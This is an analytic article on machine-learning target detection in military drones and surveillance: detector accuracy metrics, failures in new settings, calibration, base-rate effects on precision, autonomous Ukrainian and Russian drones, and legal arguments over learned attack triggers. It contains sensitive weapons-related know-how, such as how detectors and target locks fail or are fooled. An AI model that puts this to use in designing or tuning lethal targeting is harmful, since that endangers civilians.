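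Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision, or AP. They sort all of a detector's boxes by confidence score and work down the list, noting at each step the precision and the share of real objects found so far. AP is the precision averaged over that share as it goes from zero to 100 percent. A perfect detector gets 100. An AP of 37 does not mean that the detector found 37 percent of the objects.

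A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The usual strict form of AP averages results over ten minimum overlaps, from 50 to 95 percent. These minimums are harder to meet for small objects. A sideways shift of 3 pixels, which an analyst would hardly notice, reduces the overlap to 54 percent (70 divided by 130) for a truck 10 pixels square, but only to 94 percent for a truck 100 pixels square.

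On the strict measure, Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 37.1 on VisDrone, the highest of the detectors they compared. It scored 62.9 on large objects and 27.6 on small ones. It did best on cars, at 64.4, followed by buses at 56.2. It scored 40.0 on trucks, 34.9 on pedestrians and 20.2 on bicycles.

The original detector had scored only 29.4. Most of the improvement came from cutting each frame into pieces and enlarging them before the network compresses them, so that a small truck fills more cells of the grid. The extra computation reduced the speed on one graphics card from about 52 frames a second to 18, which is too slow to process every frame of ordinary video as it arrives.

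Zhang and colleagues also sorted the VisDrone images by weather and light, trained detectors only on cloudy daytime images, and tested them on the rest. The table compares their detector with YOLO26, a recent model in a widely used family of fast detectors.

| Test images | YOLO26 (AP) | LiG-DETR (AP) | LiG-DETR, small objects only (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, as in training | 33.0 | 34.8 | 23.6 |
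| Sunny | 20.6 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Dusk | 24.4 | 30.2 | 18.9 |
| Fog | 21.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 |
| Night | 13.5 | 22.0 | 9.7 |
| Rain (45 images) | 24.6 | 32.4 | 14.6 |

On cloudy images the two detectors score almost the same. At night, LiG-DETR keeps 63 percent of its cloudy score and YOLO26 keeps only 41 percent, so testing on cloudy images alone would reveal little of the difference between them. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, also found that every detector lost accuracy when conditions changed, but by different amounts. The most stable detector fell from 0.880 to 0.799 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while most members of the YOLO family lost considerably more.

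Oddly, sunny images were harder than dusk images in the weather table. The groups probably differ in streets, crowds and camera heights as well as light. Some objects are also harder to see at night, so training a detector on night images would not remove all of the loss.

*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) describes how dense fog blurs objects seen from high up until detectors confuse them with structures in the background. An experiment cited in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that training detectors on bad-weather images generally works better than cleaning up foggy images before detection.

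Another recent approach lets the user type in what to look for, with no new training. These models learned from enormous numbers of captioned pictures, mostly taken from the ground. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several on aerial images, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of objects found and runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score was 0.53 on clean images with clear objects and 0.12 on dense scenes. The models had learned to recognize a car by features such as its wheels, which are hidden from directly above, and adding "aerial view of" to the request did not fix that. General-purpose chat models that accept images also did badly in a 2025 test, locating cars with a precision below 10 percent. But the test used small models and ones that their makers have since replaced, so the result is a poor guide to what the newest models can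 do.

### Unfamiliar places

A setting can change in more than its weather. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, distinguishes changes in how the images look, which objects are common, and what surrounds them, such as a car being in a parking lot instead of on a street. Moving to another country usually changes all three. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven models succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the models performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off.

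These figures were reported from operations, with no account of how they were measured. Fang, Jeon and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a controlled experiment in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025). They trained four detectors to find cars and other small vehicles in aerial photographs of Selwyn, a district of New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah. They also trained the same four detectors on photographs of Utah. Both sets of photographs had a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, but the New Zealand vehicles were mostly on orderly streets, while Utah had sand, rock and many off-road vehicles.

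Every detector trained on New Zealand data scored at least 25.7 points of average precision (AP) lower in Utah than its counterpart trained on Utah data. This was the lenient form of AP, which requires only 50 percent overlap. Someone from New Zealand would easily recognize a car in Utah, so the size of the loss suggests that the detectors had learned a good deal about New Zealand as well as about cars.

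Fang and colleagues then tried to close the gap with artificial images. They further trained a program that generates pictures from text, using images of both places, so that it could produce aerial views of Utah with cars in them. While the program draws a picture, its internal values show which parts of the image correspond to the word "car", and the researchers used these values to draw the boxes automatically. They then trained the detectors on the labelled artificial images. The only human labels they needed from Utah were whether each image contained a vehicle.

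| Detector | Trained on New Zealand only | With artificial Utah images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 | 16.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 12.5 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 | 16.3 |

This is a real improvement, but the gaps were at least 25.7 points, and even the best gain covers less than two thirds of a gap that size. Five older methods, which adapt a detector to a new place without any labels from it, did much worse. All of them scored below an unadapted detector of the same type, in one case by 24 points. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) gives a likely reason, that such methods treat a change of setting as a single difference. It recommends finding out which particular differences harm detection before trying to correct them.

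The surest remedy is to train on labelled images from the new place. Maven's team did this in 2017 and again in 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how staff supporting Ukraine gathered more satellite imagery and got the algorithms retrained overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. But hardly any local images exist on the first day of a war, when a commander would most like to rely on the software.

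Labelling also takes a lot of work. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and it is hard to get pictures of an enemy's missile launchers from every angle. Even good models become less accurate as armies repaint and modify their vehicles. Pierson complains that approval procedures make this worse by freezing a model at the version that passed, which prevents quick updates. Her complaint is fair, but nightly updates would leave little time to test each version.

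### Recognising the grass

A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. If every picture of a certain tank shows the same field behind it, the model can score well by recognizing the field instead of the tank.

Researchers have studied this most closely in radar images, because of a data set called MSTAR. The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released it in the late 1990s, and it became the standard test for recognising vehicles by radar. The usual task is to tell apart ten classes of vehicle, all on flat grassland, and the same background turns up in the training images and the test images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) brings together what happened when researchers interfered with that background. ("SAR" is synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from many echoes.)

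A network trained only on backgrounds, with no vehicles in the images, still identified the missing vehicle more than 40 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing among ten vehicles. In another study, removing the background from test images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 98 percent to 33 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent it reached when the vehicle was hidden.

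The drop to 33 percent probably overstates the problem, because a vehicle on a blank background is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A fairer test is to swap in a different patch of ground, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent. The 2026 paper found the same effect with a modern network, so better software alone has not fixed the problem.

The grass was an easier clue than the vehicles, but the vehicles can also be recognised on their own. Researchers reached 97.2 percent accuracy with images of only the vehicle, and 77.0 percent with only its radar shadow. Outside the laboratory, a model that relies on the background could miss a launcher parked in a farmyard, or flag a baker's van because it is parked at a barracks.

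Developers can partly correct a network's reliance on the background by training it on vehicles cut out of their surroundings or pasted onto many different backgrounds. They can also start from a network that has already learned shapes and textures from ordinary photographs. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that this reduced one network's reliance on the background and raised its accuracy from 55 to 98 percent. The higher accuracy alone is weak evidence that the reliance fell, since a model that relies on the background can also reach 98 percent on MSTAR, but the paper measured the reliance separately.

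Pasting vehicles onto new backgrounds has a limit in radar. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a larger and more varied data set, shows that the same vehicle at the same angle produces a clearly different radar image in different scenes. A vehicle cut from a grass scene and pasted onto sand would still have the echo it had on grass. It is better to collect images of each vehicle in many places, but this is slow and expensive. Testers can easily check whether a model relies on the background by covering up the vehicles and seeing whether it still identifies them.

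### Scores that run too high

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental targeting model. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost straight above, the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90 percent.

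The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which of them caused the failure. Simpson was giving round numbers in a talk, but the gap between 25 and 90 is too wide for rounding to explain. Simpson was right to consider it more worrying than the low accuracy, because an analyst who trusted the scores would have expected about 90 missiles in every 100 flags and got 25.

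A model is well calibrated if its scores match its results, so that nine in ten flags with a score of 0.9 are right. The formula for the score does not guarantee this. Training raises *z* for the trucks in the training images and lowers it for everything else in them. It does not determine what *z* should be for a view unlike those images, yet the formula turns any *z* into a plausible-looking score. The model may also have no class for "something else", in which case it can only score a strange object by its resemblance to the classes it was trained on.

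Scores from different models are not on the same scale. To keep only the most reliable boxes, Fang and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.7 for two of their detectors and at 0.95 for the other two. An analyst who sees "0.8" beside a box therefore learns little from it unless somebody has worked out how often that model has been right at that score in similar conditions.

The main remedy is to measure how often the model's flags are right at each score. Engineers run the model on labelled images that it did not train on, group the flags by score, and count how many in each group are right. If only 60 percent of the flags scored around 0.9 are right, the software can display 0.6 instead. This corrects the score but does not make the model any better at finding missiles, and the correction holds only for conditions like those in the labelled images. Engineers can also have the software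 measure how much a new image differs from the training images and withhold the score when the difference passes a threshold, which they have to choose. In Simpson's case, a correction based on the slanted views would not have helped, because the model did well on those views and its high scores would have looked justified.

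## Combining rules with learned scores

A threshold already combines the two kinds of trigger, because a person sets it and a model produces the scores that are compared with it. Most working systems also have other written rules. A commander may limit the search for trucks to one valley, an analyst may ask only about trucks that stop at a certain house, and a list of protected sites may block an attack on a target the software finds.

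| Arrangement | Example | What people fix in advance | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule limits where the model looks | Search this valley from dusk to dawn | The place and the hours | What counts as a target there |
| A rule acts on the model's labels | Flag any "truck" that stops at a listed house | The pattern of events | Whether the shape is a truck |
| People choose the features and the model weighs them | Score vehicles on their stops, speed and hours | Which facts may count | How much each fact counts |
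| A threshold turns a score into a yes or no | Flag everything above 0.8 | How high a score must be | Which objects score that high |
| A rule vetoes the result | Never attack a site on the no-strike list | The exceptions | Everything else |

A rule that acts on labels usually doesn't check whether they are correct. If the model labels a hay cart as a truck, the rule flags the cart when it stops at the listed house. People can write rules that discard absurd labels, such as a "truck" 30 metres long, but a hay cart is close enough to a truck in size to pass that check.

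### Learned weights on written features

When people choose the features, training sets the weight of each one. The rule for roadside bombs required all four of its conditions to hold, so it missed the bomb-layer whom a motorbike dropped off. A model can instead add up the weights of the conditions that hold. Suppose training sets the weights at 1 for stopping on the road, 0.5 for staying over ten minutes, 1 for night and 3 for digging, and the model subtracts 4 from the total. The result is the raw number *z*, which the model converts to a score with the same formula that detectors use.

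| Who is there | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-layer who parks and digs | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Bomb-layer whom a motorbike drops off | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Farmer clearing an irrigation channel after dark | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Road crew working by day | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Road crew working at night | 1.5 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the trigger flags both bomb-layers but not the daytime road crew. It still flags the farmer and the night crew, who score the same as the first bomb-layer. The four questions have the same answers for all three, so no set of weights can separate them without a fifth question.

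This kind of model is much easier to inspect than a vision network, since anyone can read five numbers and object to one of them. It still inherits the errors of whatever software detects the digging. And training finds a weight for any feature that people put in, including "man aged 20 to 40", if it helps to predict the labels. (The American SKYNET programme, which scored phone users in Pakistan, worked broadly like this.)

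### No-strike lists

A veto can only remove targets, so adding one never puts anybody new at risk. How much it protects people depends on what it tests. A no-strike list gives the coordinates of hospitals, schools and similar places, and it works even if the model cannot recognise a hospital. A veto on labels, such as "never attack an ambulance", is weaker. If the model recognises 90 percent of ambulances, the veto does not protect the other 10 percent.

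A list of coordinates fails when its records are out of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the American war with Iran, killing at least 168 people. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school building was inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Whatever went wrong in that strike, a no-strike list based on images from before the wall could easily have treated the school as part of the base.

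### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of flags that are right:

*precision = right flags ÷ (right flags + wrong flags)*

Suppose there are 100 fighters among 100,000 people, and a model flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 fighters and 999 of the other 99,900 people, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags are right, a precision of about 8 percent.

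The low base rate causes this. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of fighters that the model flags and *f* the share of other people that it flags, then

*precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)*

When *b* is 0.001, the few fighters add little to the numerator, while even a small *f* applies to nearly the whole population.

Suppose a commander limits the same model to a zone of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters. It flags 45 fighters and about 10 of the 950 others, so precision rises to about 83 percent. The model does not score the 50 fighters who live outside the zone.

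Another option is to require two models to agree. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will flag 81 percent of fighters (0.9 × 0.9) and one in 10,000 of the others (0.01 × 0.01). Precision over the whole population is then about 89 percent. The table compares these options and some variations. The figures for the higher threshold are based on a model that flags 60 percent of fighters and 0.1 percent of others.

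| Arrangement | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, everyone | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| One model, zone only | 45 | about 10 | 83% | 55 |
| One model, higher threshold | 60 | about 100 | 38% | 40 |
| Two models, independent errors | 81 | about 10 | 89% | 19 |
| Two models, a tenth of wrong flags shared | 81 | about 100 | 45% | 19 |
| Two models, identical errors | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |

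The model is 90 times as likely to flag a fighter as it is to flag anyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 90. Across the whole population, a flag raises those odds from 1:999 to 90:999. In the zone, it raises them from 1:19 to 90:19. A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by 90 again.

The zone raises precision because people believed, before the model ran, that fighters were more concentrated there. If they were wrong and the zone has only one fighter per thousand people, like everywhere else, precision falls back to 8 percent. The zone protects everyone outside it from being wrongly flagged, but a civilian inside still has the same 1 percent chance of a wrong flag.

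Independence between models is hard to achieve. Two vision models trained on similar images will tend to mistake the same shovel for a rifle. Using different sensors helps with this, but the models can still make the same mistake about a person. For example, a model that uses phone data and one that uses movement data may both classify a man who delivers food to fighters as a fighter.

Shared errors are also hard to test for. Both models wrongly flag one civilian in 10,000 if their errors are independent, and one in 1,000 if a tenth of the wrong flags are shared. A test on 1,000 known civilians would very probably show no shared errors in the first case, but it would also show none in the second case 37 percent of the time. A developer could therefore find no shared errors in a fairly large test and still not know whether precision will be 89 percent or 45 percent.

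### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold means fewer wrong flags and more misses, and no calculation about the model alone can say where to stop. It depends on how bad each error is. Let *c* be the harm from a wrong flag, *m* the harm from a miss, and *p* the chance that the flag is right. Passing the flag on does less expected harm than dropping it if (1 − *p*) × *c* is smaller than *p* × *m*, which works out as

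*p > c ÷ (c + m)*

A threshold that is sensible for alerts can be far too low for attacks, even with the same model and data. Suppose an analyst can dismiss a wrong flag with one glance, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong flag. The software should then show the analyst anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being right, so even flags with 8 percent precision are worth looking at. Now suppose the flag leads straight to an attack, and killing a bystander is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go. The chance of being right must then exceed 90 percent, so a flag at 89 percent falls just short.

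The formula needs a real probability, and a raw confidence score may not be one, as General Simpson's missile detector showed. A correction measured in one place can also fail in another because the base rate differs. Engineers who tested the fighter model in the zone would conclude that its flags are right 83 percent of the time. Outside the zone, where the other 50 fighters are spread among 99,000 people, its flags are right only about 4 percent of the time.

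### Finding meetings at Los Alamos

*A Framework for Activity Detection in Wide-Area Motion Imagery* (Porter, Ruggiero and Morrison, 2009) describes a search tool built at Los Alamos National Laboratory to find places where two, three or four cars had met. Wide-area video has so few frames per second that trackers keep losing cars, and the tracker used in the paper typically broke a single journey into 10 to 100 fragments. The tool works directly with these fragments.

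1. Software picks out moving objects by comparing each pixel with a statistical model of the background, then links each object to the nearest one in the next frame.
2. The user states how close two stops must be to count as related, for example within 25 metres and five minutes of each other. The software groups the ends of fragments by this rule, and groups the beginnings in the same way.
3. The largest groups mostly come from busy junctions, so the user can exclude them.
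4. Where a group of beginnings follows a group of ends at nearly the same spot, some cars stopped and some cars later left. That is a possible meeting.
5. The software ranks the possible meetings by features that the user selects and weights, such as the length of the stop.

Two features helped most. The first is the total distance between where cars stopped and where cars left from, with arrivals and departures paired to make that total as small as possible. If three cars stop and three leave from the same three spots, the total is zero, and the stop looks like a real meeting rather than a tracking error. The second is how often cars stop at that place, which the software calculates from the accumulated video. Porter and colleagues considered it typically impossible to pick out a meeting at a fast-food drive-through, where cars stop all day.

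People therefore set the distances, features and weights, and only the idea of what is normal came from the data. The researchers suggested that machine learning could set the weights later. They tried the tool on video of four areas where they knew certain meetings had taken place.

| Area | Candidates reviewed | Meetings found | Precision | Known meetings found | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
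| 1 | 500 | 84 | 17% | 8 of 16 | 90 minutes |
| 2 | 250 | 9 | 4% | 3 of 5 | 45 minutes |
| 3 | 250 | 19 | 8% | 0 of 4 | 45 minutes |
| 4 | 250 | 11 | 4% | 1 of 5 | 45 minutes |

The tool was useful despite these very low precisions. The researchers estimated that an unaided search of the first area would take seven and a half days of round-the-clock watching, and people who worked with such video called that estimate optimistic. An analyst with the tool found all 16 known meetings in about ten hours. But an analyst who stopped after the first batch in the third area would have missed every known meeting there, while believing they had checked the most promising candidates.

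Nearly all the wrong candidates wasted only a few seconds each, because a person checked them before anything else happened. Most of the 84 meetings in the first area were unrelated to the test. They were presumably chance encounters, and an analyst looking for a bomb cell would have had to sort through them as well.

### VIRAT and PerSEAS

DARPA took this approach further in two related programmes. VIRAT ran standing alerts on live drone video to detect short events in a small area, and analysts could also use it to search archived footage. PerSEAS, short for Persistent Stare Exploitation and Analysis System, was meant to link many events across a whole town over hours or days. According to Route Fifty's *New analysis tools help troops sift through mountains of video data*, some of VIRAT's algorithms also ran inside PerSEAS. In 2011, PerSEAS needed more development before field tests.

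Mita Desai, who managed both programmes, said they looked for activities rather than objects because bombers "look, dress and drive vehicles like those around them" and so have to be identified by what they do. She also said the aim was to reduce analysts' workload, not to replace the analysts.

Before PerSEAS, analysts traced vehicles to and from the scene of an attack by hand. This took many hours and produced a text report or sketch that other software could not use, according to Defense Update's *The New Generation of Persistent Wide Area Motion Video Surveillance (WAMI) Systems*. PerSEAS was to join up broken tracks and then trigger on patterns that users wrote, threat activity it had learned from earlier cases, and anything unusual.

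It was also supposed to pool weak pieces of evidence, which can work well. Suppose that one journey in 10,000 belongs to a bomb attack, and that a certain clue, such as a detour around a checkpoint, is ten times as common on those journeys as on others. With one clue, the chance that a journey belongs to an attack is about 0.1 percent. With three independent clues of that strength, it is about 9 percent, enough to be worth an analyst's time. But clues that share a cause add little to one another. A cigarette smuggler, for example, also avoids the checkpoint, drives at night and switches cars, all because he is smuggling.

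*Algorithms for behavior recognition in wide-area video of urban environments* reports an experiment from this period that suggests how well patterns of activity can work when the labels they rely on are correct. Researchers described activities as networks of roles and relations, then searched for matches in aerial video of the Ohio State University campus from 2006 and 2007. Their best algorithm was right 67 percent of the time about the activities of cars, 70 percent about people, 97 percent about groups and 96 percent about complex activities. More complex patterns did better because they have more parts that must fit together.

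However, the researchers had labelled the objects and movements by hand, because the video was too poor and the tracks too unreliable. In a real system, a detector and a tracker supply those labels, and their errors compound. There were also no bombers on the campus, so the researchers could not test whether the method would distinguish an ambush from a delivery round.

### Learned guidance on Ukrainian drones

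Ukraine uses the most widespread current combination, in which a person picks the target and a learned tracker finishes the attack. Pilots fly small attack drones by live video, so they need a radio link until impact. Russian jamming often breaks that link just before the drone arrives.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration of the Lupynis, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, used by dozens of military units. The pilot flew it by hand and selected a moving car, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car. The software can handle about the last 500 metres of a flight. It runs on a small onboard computer and uses a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

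When the pilot marks the target, a tracker of this general kind turns that patch of the picture into a set of numbers. In each new frame, it searches around the last position for the patch whose numbers match best, and steers to keep it in the centre of the view. The car grows and changes shape as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep updating what it is looking for. These updates can cause errors. If a tree hides the car for a moment, the software may start treating part of the tree as part of the target.

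Models took on this job early because it is narrow. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that models are easier to fit into drones when they do predictable, specific tasks that need little processing power or memory. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that The Fourth Law's module cost only $50 to $100 and that the most widely used rival system could follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

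The gain appears to be large. In March 2025, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the success rate of ordinary piloted drones at around 10 to 20 percent and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 percent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones often took one or two. These figures came from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems, and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Still, the improvement is too big for these problems to explain all of it, and it makes sense given how often jamming defeats a pilot.

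Target-tracking software can complete an attack after the pilot loses contact with the drone, as it did near the village of Borysivka. Two pilots had tried to hit a group of Russian drone operators in some warehouses, but jamming brought their drones down. A third pilot, using a drone called the Bumblebee, locked onto a warehouse that his navigator had checked against a map, then flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost contact on the way down but still hit the building, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. The software only had to stay locked on the building the men had chosen, without recognizing it as a warehouse or identifying who was inside.

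### Testing the lock

In September 2026 Ukraine published the results of its first large test of such systems under one scenario. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. (Brave1 is the state's defence technology cluster.)

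A buyer can learn little about any one product from three attempts, because a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. The group result is more convincing. If all seven drones hit only half the time, six or more would pass in only about 6 percent of such tests. The published scenario mentions no decoys or civilian cars, so the test seems to have measured whether a drone can reach a vehicle, not whether it can tell vehicles apart.

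Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many Ukrainian drones now work this way. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military aimed to have AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In January 2026 drones flown entirely by people were still numerous and caused most casualties, according to VTC News. The defence ministry said in September that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but we can't tell how many hits that is without the starting number. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

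The ministry also says that a human makes the decision to use the weapon. With a target lock, this is true in an important sense, since a person looks at a particular object and picks it. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a civilian may walk up to the target in that time. CSIS says operators can override the software, but they can't once jamming has cut the link, which is when the software is most useful.

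The pilot's choice of target may also depend on a model. CSIS found that recognition software on Ukrainian drones could identify targets at an average distance of one kilometre in combat, and could detect targets under some camouflage that fools the human eye. If the software draws a box around something the pilot can barely make out, selecting that target is close to accepting the software's flag.

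### Drones that pick the object themselves

People now give some drones only an area, and the drones find targets there themselves, so the main rule people set is about the area. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the publisher Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and then use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. The model learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

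Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes the Hornet differently in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He says it stays in contact with its operator by satellite and uses a target lock when a steep dive breaks the connection. He adds that all systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Perhaps the Hornet can work both ways, or perhaps the AI finds targets and an operator approves them, which Brown's description does not rule out. The Bumblebee can also work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

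The clearest case without an operator is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, lists the reasons to think nobody was steering. The group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas, and sent out no radio signals. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. It appears that people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left the model to choose a target there, such as a propane tank.

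The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts, although reporters saw the computers in two other drones from the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its chosen target, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths therefore do not show that the model misidentified anything. Even a perfect detector of propane tanks would not have removed the danger to civilians created by the choice of place.

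Ukraine is moving the same way. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said the country had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, although CSIS had written in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The people CSIS interviewed may not have known about these attacks or may not have mentioned them, or Fedorov may have been using "autonomous" for drones that finished an attack after a person had picked the target.

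In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that an operator should bring the drone to the target's area before letting it search. A drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. A short search in a small area limits that danger, and it usually improves precision if the area contains a high share of targets.

People on the ground can also counter the learned component. In Zaporizhzhia, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks so that the tanks no longer look like those in the training images.

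## Arguments for requiring rules or allowing learned triggers

When a drone picks its own target, a wrong match can kill someone before anyone checks it. Some people would therefore let only written rules start an attack. Others would accept a learned trigger wherever it makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives. Both sides accept models that send alerts to analysts, so they disagree mainly about the use of force.

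### Foreseeing what will start an attack

One argument for rules is about prediction.

1. *People who use force must be able to foresee what will set it off.* They cannot foresee everything. A gunner does not know where each shell will land, but he knows how widely his shells scatter and can keep them away from a village. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon needs similar knowledge, namely what sorts of thing it may attack and how often it gets them wrong.
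2. *A written rule gives them that knowledge.* A short rule that an instrument can test does. A weapon that homes on certain radar pulses will not attack a school bus unless somebody has put a radar on it, and its operator can work that out at a desk. But written does not always mean readable. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, notes that a computer's operating system can run to about 100 million lines of instructions. And the Harpy's clear rule still leaves its operator not knowing who lives beside the radar.
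3. *A learned trigger does not.* Nobody can read its condition off the weights. Its defenders answer that testing gives a commander what the gunner has, an error rate. This is a good answer as long as the war resembles the test. Shells scatter in much the same way in the next valley, whereas detectors trained in New Zealand did far worse in Utah.

This is a strong argument against using a learned trigger for attacks in a place where nobody has tested it. It gives much less support to written rules in general, because a rule such as "armed men in trucks" is predictable only to someone who knows what the software will count as armed.

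### What a lawyer can review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires legal reviews. Critics argue that learned triggers make such a review ineffective.

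1. *Lawyers must review a weapon before soldiers use it.* Hardly anyone disputes this, though people disagree about how long it should take. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The ten days start once the lawyers have the information they need, and these weapons mostly attack machines, so that may be enough. It would be very short for a weapon that attacks people.
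2. *To review it, they must know on what condition it attacks.* Lawyers approve guided missiles without following the guidance equations, because tests show how close the missiles land to the aim point. They could treat a learned trigger the same way. The trouble is that a test of a trigger has to sample everything the weapon might mistake for a target, which is a much longer list. A lawyer who reads the roadside-bomb rule can think of the farmer and the night road crew in a few minutes. With a learned trigger, somebody has to find pictures of them and run the model.
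3. *Retraining can change a learned condition without anyone seeing how.* People also edit rules, but a lawyer can read the edit. The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI weapon on new data. Both demands make sense, but a team that retrains a model overnight, as Maven's did in 2022, would have to decide by morning whether the change was substantial.

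A learned trigger can pass a legal review, but the review takes more work than one for a rule-based trigger, depends on which situations the testers think to try, and has to be done repeatedly. A ministry that wants quick approvals and frequent updates will be tempted to skip parts of it.

### A ban learned from examples

Schieman, who teaches at West Point, the US Army's academy, makes a more philosophical argument.

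1. *An acceptable autonomous weapon must at least obey the law of war.* That includes the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, which has no exceptions.
2. *A model trained on lawful attacks learns, at best, something close to that ban.* Training finds a pattern that fits the examples, and many patterns can fit. Suppose that no civilian in the training data ever stood near a mortar. Then "do not attack civilians" and "do not attack people who are far from a mortar" fit the data equally well. Schieman sees a vast moral difference between an absolute ban and one that applies only when other things are equal.
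3. *Nobody can be confident which pattern it has learned.* Testers can show the model a civilian beside a mortar, if they think of it. Schieman adds that trained models cope with cases that lie between their examples but struggle beyond them. As a general claim this has aged, because the largest models now handle many tasks that they never trained on, and he allowed for surprises of that kind. It is still a fair description of the small vision models that fly on drones.
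4. *Something close is not good enough.* The roboticist Ronald Arkin would disagree. In a 2009 book he argued that autonomous weapons need only do better than soldiers, who break the law often enough. On this view the weapon must act as the law requires, and it doesn't matter whether the law appears anywhere in its software. Schieman admits some sympathy for this. He replies that complying with a rule is different from following it. Someone who types with shoes on complies with an imaginary rule that requires shoes at the keyboard, but the rule explains nothing about what they do. Criminal courts, too, look at intent as well as conduct.

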